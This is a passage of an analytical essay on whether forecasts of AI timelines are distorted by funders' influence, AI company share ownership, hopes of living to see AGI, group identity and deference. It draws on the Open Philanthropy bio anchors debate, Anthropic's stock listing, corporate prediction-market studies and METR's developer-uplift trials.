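Yudkowsky asked insiders to correct him with evidence that, before ChatGPT came out, people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding or had the funder's reputation behind them. He did not consider it enough that the funder had tolerated dissent among its staff. He also gave the funder no credit for conceding a 10% chance by 2036. He compared that to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who tells people heading for the lifeboats that, in his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week.

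In the comments on the post, he suggested two ways the funder could have affected what researchers said. It could have chosen applicants who already agreed with it, and researchers could have known implicitly "where their bread is buttered". He had no estimate of how much each contributed. He blamed the people who selected and rewarded a forecaster more than the forecaster herself.

#### Whether the median controlled the grants

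Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety lab Redwood Research, disputed the claim about grants. He had the impression that most of the funder's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky had described, because many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. He added that many of them also had median timelines under 30 years, and that the funder's AI safety programme would have looked completely different if it had assumed AI was more than 30 years away. Yudkowsky replied that funders who think disaster is distant but pay for research "just in case" tend to get research that does net harm.

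Shlegeris also has an interest, since his lab has received money from the funder, and he gave an impression when a count of grants would have been better. But Cotra had described the same policy to Filan in 2021, before ChatGPT and long before this argument. The grants therefore seem to have depended less on the 2050 median than on the chance of a much earlier date. Yudkowsky's critics have the better evidence on this point, but it doesn't answer his complaint about what the funder told the public.

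#### Whether it taught grantees what to say

Rohin Shah, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised the funder's views in about 2020. But he remembered its staff trying to keep those views from spreading. While he was at a Berkeley research centre that the funder supported, he asked a staff member for their view on a question, and they declined to answer so that grantees wouldn't fit their opinions to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to do that.

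He accepted that researchers might have conformed anyway. He said there was "a ton of deference" to the funder in some communities, but guessed that this came more from the staff's reputation as good thinkers than from their control of money. He compared it to the deference Yudkowsky receives from his admirers.

The staff member's silence is good evidence about intentions, but it was a weak safeguard because any applicant could look up Karnofsky's estimate, public since 2016, and Cotra's, public since 2020. Shah's distinction between reputation and money is hard to apply when one organisation provides most of a field's grants. A researcher who adopts its views because its staff seem wise will also find it easier to get funded, and may not know which of the two influenced her. Yudkowsky remembers staff saying what to address, while Shah remembers them refusing to say what they thought, so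 the two may have met different staff.

#### Whether it held back a shorter forecast

Open Philanthropy published Davidson's 2023 model two months after ChatGPT came out. The model's median was about ten years earlier than Cotra's. An engineer who had worked on it confirmed that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that an essentially final version existed well before ChatGPT. Shah had already doubted that the funder had waited until short timelines were respectable, because a large bureaucracy was unlikely to notice the change in mood, revise its strategy and polish a long technical report in two months. The funder's reports normally took more than a year, much of it spent on expert review.

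This rules out the idea that ChatGPT prompted the report. It also means that for about a year the funder had a model with a shorter median in progress while the public knew only the longer estimate. Slow reviewing is enough to explain the delay, but outsiders were still left with an outdated idea of what the funder's researchers were finding.

#### What it rewarded

The funder also ran an essay contest in 2023 for challenges to its views on AI. Yudkowsky complained that all the prize money went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk. In the comments on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a representative of the funder explained that it wanted the best challenges to its own position, so the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical of AI risk than it was. That explains only half of the pattern, because an essay arguing for much shorter timelines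 would also have challenged the funder's position. The result is what Yudkowsky's theory would predict, though the judges may have received few good essays arguing for shorter timelines.

His other example of hired forecasters pleasing a funder was weaker. He cited the low odds that superforecasters had given to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One commenter pointed out that the funder's staff expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so forecasters trying to please them would have raised their odds.

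### Where the 2050 forecast went wrong

By early 2026 most people in the debate expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and a median in the 2050s looked much too late. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense, with the economy doubling every two and a half years, has not arrived, so nobody can score her predicted date yet. But Alexander checked her inputs against six years of data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

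He used a report card by John Crox, who had compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.6 in the sum above, presumably because Cotra expected spending to surge until 2025 and then slow down.) Their forecasts of spending and prices were fairly close. They had left out longer training runs, which added a little. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they had put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Raw computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as much as they had expected from hardware, spending and better algorithms together.

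Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The best 2019 system needed about 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra thought this probably overstated progress towards transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition but could not yet train a transformative model and measure the improvement. She therefore assumed longer halving times, of two years or more, and said that many readers would want to change her figures.

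This is where a motive could have entered, because the evidence left the choice to her judgement. The simplified sum for the medium-horizon anchor shows how much depended on it:

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2.6 | 2047 |
| The 2020 study's rate for algorithms, without shading | 3.1 | 2043 |
| The observed rate for algorithms | 5.6 | 2035 |
| The observed rates for everything | 10.7 | 2031 |

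Removing the shading moves the date by only four years. Another eight years come from the fact that algorithms for the most advanced AI systems were improving much faster than those for recognising images, which the study did not include. A forecaster with no employer could therefore have made most of this mistake. Alexander explains that later research found large differences in the speed of progress between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones.

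When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to about 2030. Alexander thought this supported the method, since correcting a couple of inputs would have produced a forecast that looked prescient six years later. He also agreed with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, that Cotra had made her model overconfident by entering the trends in prices and algorithms as single numbers instead of ranges. It gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical median.

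#### Kokotajlo's version of the spreadsheet

Kokotajlo recalled in the 2025 thread that, before the data came in, he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each parameter to what he thought was right, and got a median of around 2030. He greatly admired the model and thought everyone should base their timelines on some variation of it. He mainly disagreed with the requirement, which he thought Cotra had set far too high, though he also worried that it might fall faster than she projected.

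In the simplified calculation, getting a date of 2030 by changing only the requirement means cutting it from 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> operations to less than 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, which is below even the median for the lifetime anchor. Kokotajlo adjusted several inputs at once, so he did not have to change any of them that much.

Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, its users did not admit that "the intuition comes first" and that they then looked for parameters to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he accepted that people generally tend to fit models to what they already believe. He was outside the funder and used the same framework at the time, but his estimate was 20 years earlier, which suggests that the 2050 median did not simply follow from the evidence available in 2020.

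### What the direction of the error suggests

Cotra's inputs erred towards later timelines, and where she had to use her judgement on algorithms, she chose the slower rate of progress. A funder that wanted to make AI look imminent should have ended up with forecasts that were too early, so this counts heavily against the sceptics' suspicion, at least as an explanation for her median.

It fits Yudkowsky's better. A foundation that wants academics and officials to take it seriously has a reason to avoid dates that sound absurd, as a median of 2030 did to most people in 2020. Commenters in the thread gave some background, including a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but would not say so publicly, and a grant to MIRI that the funder kept small partly for appearances.

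Karnofsky also expressed a preference for later dates in his 2021 summary of bio anchors, *Forecasting transformative AI*. He wrote that the report seemed to him more likely to be too conservative, meaning too late, than too aggressive. But he had "an intuitive preference" for erring on the conservative side, and his best guesses stayed close to Cotra's. Wanting to meet a high burden of proof is a respectable reason for this, but it is still a reason to publish a later date than the arguments seemed to support, and Karnofsky was one of the two people running the organisation.

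A reader of Alexander's retrospective proposed a stronger version, in which social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that he had considered this and come to believe it less, because Cotra had only one real study of algorithmic progress to work from and most of her other inputs were about right. The reader countered with her 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040 through several changes, none of them simply a faster rate for algorithms. Cotra said these included a lower bar for what counts as transformative and a greater chance that training with short horizons would be enough. So she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 in other ways, but did not. However, she made these changes before ChatGPT,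 when the pressure to sound moderate had not yet eased much, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast that simply follows respectable opinion.

Comparing Cotra's forecast with those of people employed elsewhere gives mixed evidence. In 2017, one commenter asked eight staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied catastrophic risks, to write down their median dates for AGI without seeing each other's. Their answers ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. They belonged to the same intellectual circle as Cotra, yet their median was 16 years earlier than the one she published in 2020. Some of the gap may come from different definitions, because AGI could exist for a while before the economy grows ten times faster. Cotra also noted in her report that advisers she respected had shorter timelines.

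Few of the superforecasters and members of the public who did worst in Todd's scoring had any reason to care what Open Philanthropy thought. Since people with no connection to the funder underestimated AI progress even more, a late forecast from inside it needs no special explanation. The funder's caution may have added several years to the date it published, but in the simplified calculation, most of the error is due to measurements that no one had made by 2020.

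## Shares, jobs and loyalty inside AI companies

Open Philanthropy paid its forecasters a salary that didn't depend on the dates they forecast. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, whose price depends on how quickly investors expect AI to improve. If money biases anyone's forecasts in this debate, it should bias those of company staff.

### What the staff own

Employees usually receive shares in one of two forms. A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share if the employee stays long enough. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the company then had about 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units outstanding. At the listing price they were worth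 $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, before tax and the cost of using the options, which averaged $2.91 a share.

The average is misleading, because early employees own far more than recent ones. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, with up to 2,800 holding more than $10 million and 600 holding more than $100 million. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day. Most of their new wealth therefore still depended on what investors would think later.

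OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, when its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Its staff have raised cash through share sales organised by the company. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), lists sales of $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that by September the company was considering a private funding round at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, three times that of a year earlier.

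Some employees prefer to keep their shares. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic staff sold less than the $5–6 billion in shares that investors were reportedly ready to buy, possibly because some expected to do better after the listing, according to 金融界. People who turn down cash for this reason presumably believe in the company's prospects, but they may believe in them partly because they own the shares.

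### Which beliefs the shares reward

The listing price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that staff had yet to receive, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). EconoTimes reported revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months, so investors were paying about 34 times annualized revenue, mostly for growth that had not happened yet.

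Suppose nearly all of an AI company's profits will come after AI can do most office work, and investors discount future profits by 10% a year. If investors decide this will happen five years later than they thought, the shares lose 38% of their value (1 − 1/1.1<sup>5</sup>), and an engineer with $10 million in shares loses $3.8 million. Her own opinion has no effect on the price, but she has a strong reason to hope the earlier date is right. A chief executive also has a reason to name an early date, because investors listen to him.

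However, shareholders are paid from profits, which depend only loosely on when AGI arrives. A company could make large profits from coding assistants even if AGI were decades away. AGI could also arrive next year and leave shareholders with little, if competitors drove prices down or a government took control. Shareholders therefore have a financial motive to believe that AI will soon be very profitable, but they have one to believe in short timelines only to the extent that investors expect AGI and profits to arrive together.

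Anthropic's business is unusually closely tied to short AI timelines. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined the registration document that the company filed before listing. He concluded that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if that plan failed. An employee who doubts that AI will soon do AI research therefore has to doubt the business plan too.

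The belief that AI will soon be dangerous or beyond control is much less useful to a shareholder. It can make a product sound powerful, but it also gives legislators a reason to delay the next model and customers a reason to hesitate. If a catastrophe happened, the shares would be worthless. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger a good deal. Companies already have legal reasons to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic would have had a second reason to say more if it had thought that talk of catastrophe would raise its share price.

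If owning shares biases people, it should push them towards thinking that AI will be powerful soon, lucrative and manageable. That matches the views of some executives quite well, but not those of a researcher who expects AGI in three years and wants the government to stop his employer from building it.

Anthropic has tried to guard against the influence of money on its decisions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by "financially disinterested" trustees, that can elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees, who hold the shares, can together overrule the trust.

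### Donors who own shares

Several of the largest donors to AI safety also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz of Open Philanthropy took part. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties to Anthropic could have affected what Open Philanthropy and its grantees said later, but they cannot explain Karnofsky's 2016 estimate or Cotra's 2020 report, because the company did not exist until 2021.

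*AI 2027* has a similar connection. Jonas Vollmer, who was on the team behind it, worked for Macroscopic Ventures, another AI safety funder and an early investor in Anthropic. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who helped to write and publicise the scenario, described the investment as a practical kind of successful forecasting. This was fair, because Anthropic was worth $60 billion at the time and about 25 times that when it listed. But the investment also gave Macroscopic a financial interest in other people believing that AI would advance quickly.

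Donors' shareholdings are hard to interpret because people who expected rapid progress in 2021 had a good reason to buy shares in AI companies. Short timelines and large holdings would therefore go together even if owning shares had no effect on anyone's judgement. A bias would show up in how these donors reacted to later bad news, for example if they were slower than other people with short timelines to accept that progress had stalled.

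Company staff may soon give far more than the established funders. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions. Cameron estimates each of the seven founders' fortunes at over $20 billion after the listing, so their pledges total more than $110 billion. That is over a thousand times what the three funders described earlier gave to AI safety in 2024, although the pledges have no deadline and can go to any kind of cause.

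A safety group that hopes for some of this money has reason to be polite about Anthropic and to want its share price to hold up, because a crash would shrink the donors' fortunes. The group can do both without predicting a particular date for AGI, and since most of the likely donors already expect AGI soon, it would gain little by shortening its forecast to please them. The greater risk is probably that groups will criticize the companies too little.

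### What employees bet on at Google, Ford and Koch

The best evidence on how employees' forecasts differ from actual outcomes comes from other industries. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied internal betting markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes basic materials. Both researchers had worked at Google, and Cowgill had helped set up its markets.

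Google let all its employees trade in an internal prediction market. Between April 2005 and September 2007, nearly 1,500 of them made about 70,000 trades in an artificial currency, mostly on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. A typical security paid one unit if a project launched on time and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 0.46 meant traders gave the launch roughly a 46% chance. At the end of each quarter, they exchanged their winnings for tickets in a raffle with $10,000 in prizes. The researchers could check whether securities that paid out on good news for Google were systematically overpriced.

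*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the Google data, found that employees overpriced good outcomes by 10 percentage points. In two-outcome markets, shares in the outcome that was better for Google traded at 46% of their full payout on average but returned about 20%.

Almost all of this optimism concerned deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that traders overpriced the on-time completion of projects by about 24 points, while their optimism about demand and quality was too small to distinguish from chance. The traders were slightly pessimistic about outside news. The 57 people whom Koch selected to trade on commodity prices, elections and other outside events showed almost no bias overall. Ford employees overestimated how much customers would like proposed car features, but the market's design made it impossible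 to separate optimism from a preference for buying.

An engineer at an AI company who predicts when AGI will arrive is partly predicting what her own colleagues will achieve by then, while a professor is predicting an outside event. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was likewise partly about its own staff's work. The Google results therefore give some reason to discount what company staff expect their own companies to achieve, and rather less reason to discount what they say about AI in general.

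The study also suggests that loyalty can bias forecasts. Employees who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely than other traders to bet on its success. They may have been overconfident about people they knew, or wanted to impress managers, who could see the prices on the company's internal home page. But traders did not always try to please managers. One leader joked about the lack of "brown-nosing" after traders had correctly bet for six quarters that Google would fail to hire a certain senior executive.

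#### Share price and length of service

When Google's share price rose by 2%, a fairly ordinary daily movement, traders priced good outcomes 3–4 points higher. The effect disappeared within two days. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attributed it to mood rather than wealth, since employees would still have been richer later in the week. A mood that fades so quickly can't explain a belief about AGI that someone holds for years, although staff might stay cheerful for a long time if their company's value keeps multiplying.

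New employees were more optimistic than their colleagues. Most had come straight from university, and the researchers suggest that they may have mistaken targets for predictions. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet 65% of the time. Experienced programmers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money from trading. By the end of the period the optimism had essentially disappeared, partly because traders learned and partly because the unsuccessful ones quit.

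Longer-serving employees at Google were less optimistic, which counts somewhat against shares as the cause. Google went public in 2004, so employees who joined before then presumably owned the most valuable shares. Still, experience may have outweighed any effect of wealth. Traders at Google learned their results within three months, so they could gain experience in a way that AGI forecasters can't.

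However, Google chose not to run markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because those markets' prices would have become inside information. The study therefore left out the beliefs that shares were most likely to affect. The researchers also did not compare employees with large and small holdings.

They also heard of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a prediction market after it forecast trouble for a project. If AI companies treat bad news similarly, their public statements will be more optimistic than their employees are.

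### How much faster staff say AI makes them

Direct evidence on AI companies comes mainly from surveys of coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers. Uplift matters for timelines because some forecasters extrapolate it to the point where companies no longer need human programmers. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026.

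People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects (METR, 2026). The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Dubach (2026) notes that the developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster, an error of about 40 percentage points.

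METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per task by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new ones, but both margins of error include no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, and these were presumably the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

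Comparing Anthropic's figure of 4 with METR's 1.04 to 1.2 may overstate the bias of Anthropic's staff, because they were using newer models several months later. A better comparison is a survey that METR (2026) ran between February and April 2026, in which 349 technical workers, mostly at universities and other companies, estimated their own uplift.

| Group | Period | Method | Uplift in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
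| METR's first trial | Early 2025 | Timed tasks | 0.84 |
| METR's second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | Timed tasks | 1.04 |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | Timed tasks | 1.2 |
| METR's survey | February–April 2026 | Self-report, median | 3 |
| Anthropic staff | April 2026 | Self-report, average | 4 |

People with no Anthropic shares gave answers not much lower than those of Anthropic's staff, and both were far above anything METR had measured. The developers in the first trial also exaggerated, without an obvious financial reason. Any exaggeration at Anthropic could therefore come mostly from ordinary misjudgement. One likely cause is that people count time "saved" on tasks they would not have done before. When METR instead asked people how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. However, only about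 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so its sample was far from random.

METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, even though their field attracts more attention when AI seems to be advancing quickly. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected.

#### Why a steady exaggeration matters less than a growing one

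Forecasters can use Anthropic's surveys even if the staff exaggerate, provided that they exaggerate consistently. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the gain is the uplift minus 1. Suppose that the true uplift is $U$, and that staff always multiply the gain by $k$, so that they report $R = 1 + k(U - 1)$. Between the two surveys, the reported gain grew by a factor of

$$\frac{R_2 - 1}{R_1 - 1} = \frac{k(U_2 - 1)}{k(U_1 - 1)} = \frac{4 - 1}{1.25 - 1} = 12$$

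The $k$ cancels out. If staff overstate the gain threefold every time, the true uplifts were 1.08 and 2, and the gain still grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. At that rate, a threefold exaggeration of the current level brings a forecast forward by only about three months.

Staff may not always exaggerate by the same factor, and their enthusiasm could easily have risen as the company's valuation climbed. If they exaggerated twice as much in the second survey as in the first, the true gain grew only sixfold. They may instead add a fixed amount to their answers. If that amount was 0.2, the true uplifts were 1.05 and 3.8, and the gain grew even faster than reported. Anthropic's survey methods also changed. METR notes that some earlier surveys had fewer than 20 respondents, while a later one was a Slack poll of 130.

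Outsiders reported much slower growth. The workers in METR's survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, so the gain doubled about every seven months. Some of the difference must be due to the questions, because value and speed are different, and people may misremember the previous year. Anthropic's staff also use their company's best models before most outsiders can. Still, if shares or loyalty distort these surveys, the distortion would affect forecasts most through the growth rate.

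### Comparing insiders with outsiders

Surveys of AI forecasts provide little evidence about whether owning shares in AI companies affects people's forecasts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same specialists, reported in late 2025 that forecasts did not differ systematically between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. Its median expert expected slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did. AI Impacts surveys thousands of academic and industry researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Neither survey isolates the effect of equity, because "industry" includes many firms whose value hardly depends on AGI, and neither compares employees who own many shares with colleagues who own few.

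METR recommends repeating its survey inside the major AI companies, so that both groups would at least answer the same questions. A stronger test would compare people at one company who do similar jobs but joined a year apart, before and after a jump in the share price. The earlier recruits would be far richer for reasons that have little to do with their opinions. If owning shares shortens people's timelines, the earlier recruits should have shorter timelines than the later ones.

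For now, the nearest substitute is to look at people who left. Kokotajlo is the best-known case, because he risked his OpenAI shares to stay free to criticise the company. He could not have known that OpenAI would withdraw the threat to departing employees' shares a few weeks after he left, once journalists had reported it. He had also forecast fast progress before he had the shares. He published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, and OpenAI hired him a year later, according to *Introducing AI 2027*.

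After he left in 2024, his median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028. The equity theory predicts a shift in that direction, but his timeline was still much shorter than that of most experts, so shares clearly don't explain his view. By then, however, he had a new reason to want to be right, since his reputation and his new organisation both depended on his forecasts.

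Others also kept or shortened their timelines. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers and said he expected AI to surpass people in 5 to 20 years, down from his earlier estimate of 30 to 50. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, published an essay two months later arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then started an investment fund based on his views about AI, so he again had a financial interest in rapid progress. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who also left in 2024, said in 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away.

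These cases are a biased sample, because someone who leaves an AI company to warn that AGI is imminent attracts reporters, while someone who leaves because they have come to think the idea is overblown usually just takes another job. The cases do show that some people expect AGI soon for reasons other than owning shares, but not how many of the thousands who stayed would have longer timelines if they owned no shares.

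## Personal hopes, group identity and deference

People who own no shares in AI companies can still have reasons to want AGI early, or to accept an early date too easily. Some hope that AGI will arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Others have friends who all expect it soon and might think less of them for disagreeing. Many have no strong wish about the date and trust someone else's estimate.

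### The hope of living to see AGI

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the dates matched for every predictor. Nobody can check this, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

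Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named the pattern after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (The Technium, 2007). His law was that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine, but they supported his law only weakly. About half placed the singularity before the predictor's death, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100. He also offered an explanation other than wishful thinking, which is that people find it hard to picture the world after they die and so set their predictions in years they can imagine.

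Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested a stricter version, in which people predict AI for about the time they expect to die. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. For 55 predictions, they could estimate the year the predictor would die, and they subtracted it from the predicted year for AI. If the stricter version were true, most of the differences would be close to zero, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero.

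Some predictions would land near the predictor's death by chance, so that figure needs a comparison. Counting one prediction per person and assuming that everyone lives to 80, six of 37 fall within five years of death and seven fall in the ten years before that, with no sign of bunching near death. Kelly's looser version is hardly better supported, since of 65 predictions, 31 put AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 put it later.

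AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a later, cleaned version of the data with 65 dated predictions instead of 95. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results that the original had listed as single predictions, and cases where one person had made several predictions within ten years. It did not repeat the lifetime test, but it checked whether old people expect AI much sooner than young people do, as they should if people place AI near the end of their lives. The correlation between age and predicted years to AI was −0.017, which is practically zero.

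Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found a more embarrassing problem with another of the paper's results, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had reached their prediction, taking it to show whether the person was an expert. Brooks and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was a mistake, but the lifetime test did not use that column.

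Maes could still have been right about her colleagues because, as AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests, copying a mind would save a person from death fairly directly, whereas human-level AI would not. The page also proposes testing for wishful thinking more generally by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

The hope of living to see AGI is also a poor explanation for most short timelines today. A thirty-year-old who expects to live to 80 would see AGI even if it took another 45 years, so this hope gives her no reason to prefer 2030 to 2060. It might influence someone who is 75 or whose parents are ill. People who think AGI will probably kill them want it to arrive later.

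Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. About a third of the 95 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. When Armstrong re-sorted the data for AI Impacts after Grace's correction, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. A researcher who predicts AI at that distance can say that her work will matter, with little risk that anyone will prove her wrong during her career. But someone who now predicts AGI within five years could soon be proved wrong, so a wish to avoid that can't be what shortened her forecast.

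### When a date shows who belongs

A belief can come to signal which group someone belongs to. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) explains how this can bias people who have no money at stake. One voter's mistake about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but if she disagrees with everyone she knows, they may decide that she is stupid or untrustworthy. So she resists evidence against her group's view without noticing it. Psychologists call this identity-protective reasoning.

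Something similar could happen in an office where everyone expects AGI by 2030. Colleagues may think a newcomer who says 2060 hasn't understood the arguments or doesn't take the work seriously. But a safety researcher who gets the date wrong may waste years on the wrong project, so she has a stronger reason than Kahan's voter to get it right.

Kahan tested the idea on 1,750 American adults. They took a short reasoning test, then rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that it was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. With no further information, people on the left and right both gave it 3.0 on average. Among participants first told that climate sceptics tended to do worse on the test, people on the left gave it 3.5 and people on the right 2.4. Among those told that sceptics did better, the left gave it 2.6 and the right 3.1. The two sides were about equally biased, which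 is a reason to expect the same of people who believe in short timelines and people who doubt them.

The effect was strongest among the highest scorers on the test. That would be worrying for AI forecasting, which attracts very analytical people, but a later study casts doubt on it. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated a related experiment from Kahan's research group with 2,355 Americans. Participants interpreted a table of results about a policy such as gun control. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get it right when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap was still 8.1 points after the researchers adjusted for their prior beliefs. Participants with stronger numerical skills did better whether or not they liked the answer. Identity therefore seems to have a real but modest effect,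 which numerical skill neither removes nor magnifies.

Professional experience may offer more protection. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, an experiment with 253 sitting judges, the judges were as culturally divided over climate change as the public. But when both groups interpreted statutes, cultural values affected only the public's answers. Judges interpret statutes for a living, and higher courts correct them. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting AGI, so forecasters are probably more like judges giving their opinions on climate change.

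People in the AI safety community have described pressures in both directions. In the comments on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), one reader warned of "anti-deference", rejecting what someone says because they belong to the other side. If Gary Marcus argues that deep learning cannot lead to AGI, people in AI safety who don't take him seriously may react by expecting AGI even sooner.

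Another member of the effective altruism movement listed personal reasons for finding it hard to accept that dangerous AI might come fairly soon. The writer wanted children and found it painful to think that AI might be the thing most likely to kill them young. The writer also enjoyed being contrarian and found it boring to agree with the movement's leading careers adviser. Another reason was that people who predict doom can be embarrassed if they are wrong, but nobody will be left to admit it if they are right.

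In that writer's circle, people could apparently gain some status by doubting the majority view. These accounts can't show which pressure is stronger overall, but the survey Alexander suggested to Taylor might.

### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Clarke was more worried about people who had never formed a view of their own. He suspected that only a small fraction of those who quote a timeline have worked one out themselves, and that everything the community knows about timelines might come from the same ten or so people.

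In October 2022, 91 readers of two forums answered a survey that asked whom they deferred to on timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's bio anchors report. Some may have overstated their independence, since people on these forums admire independent thinking. One reader admitted that Cotra's dates, and Kokotajlo's much earlier ones, had largely shaped even views that felt like the reader's own. Deference does not in itself favour early dates, since a person deferring that year would have said about 2040 if they copied Cotra and a year before 2030 if they copied Kokotajlo.

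Deference can also be hard to notice. Another reader pointed out that someone who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may believe she is weighing the reasons when she is trusting the speaker. She also can't tell which counterarguments the speaker has left out.

A standard formula shows how much evidence a crowd loses in this way. Suppose that $n$ people each predict a date, that their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of $r$. If $r$ is 0 their mistakes are unrelated, and if it is 1 they all make the same mistake. The variance of the average forecast is

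$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

The average of $m$ fully independent forecasters would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of opinions:

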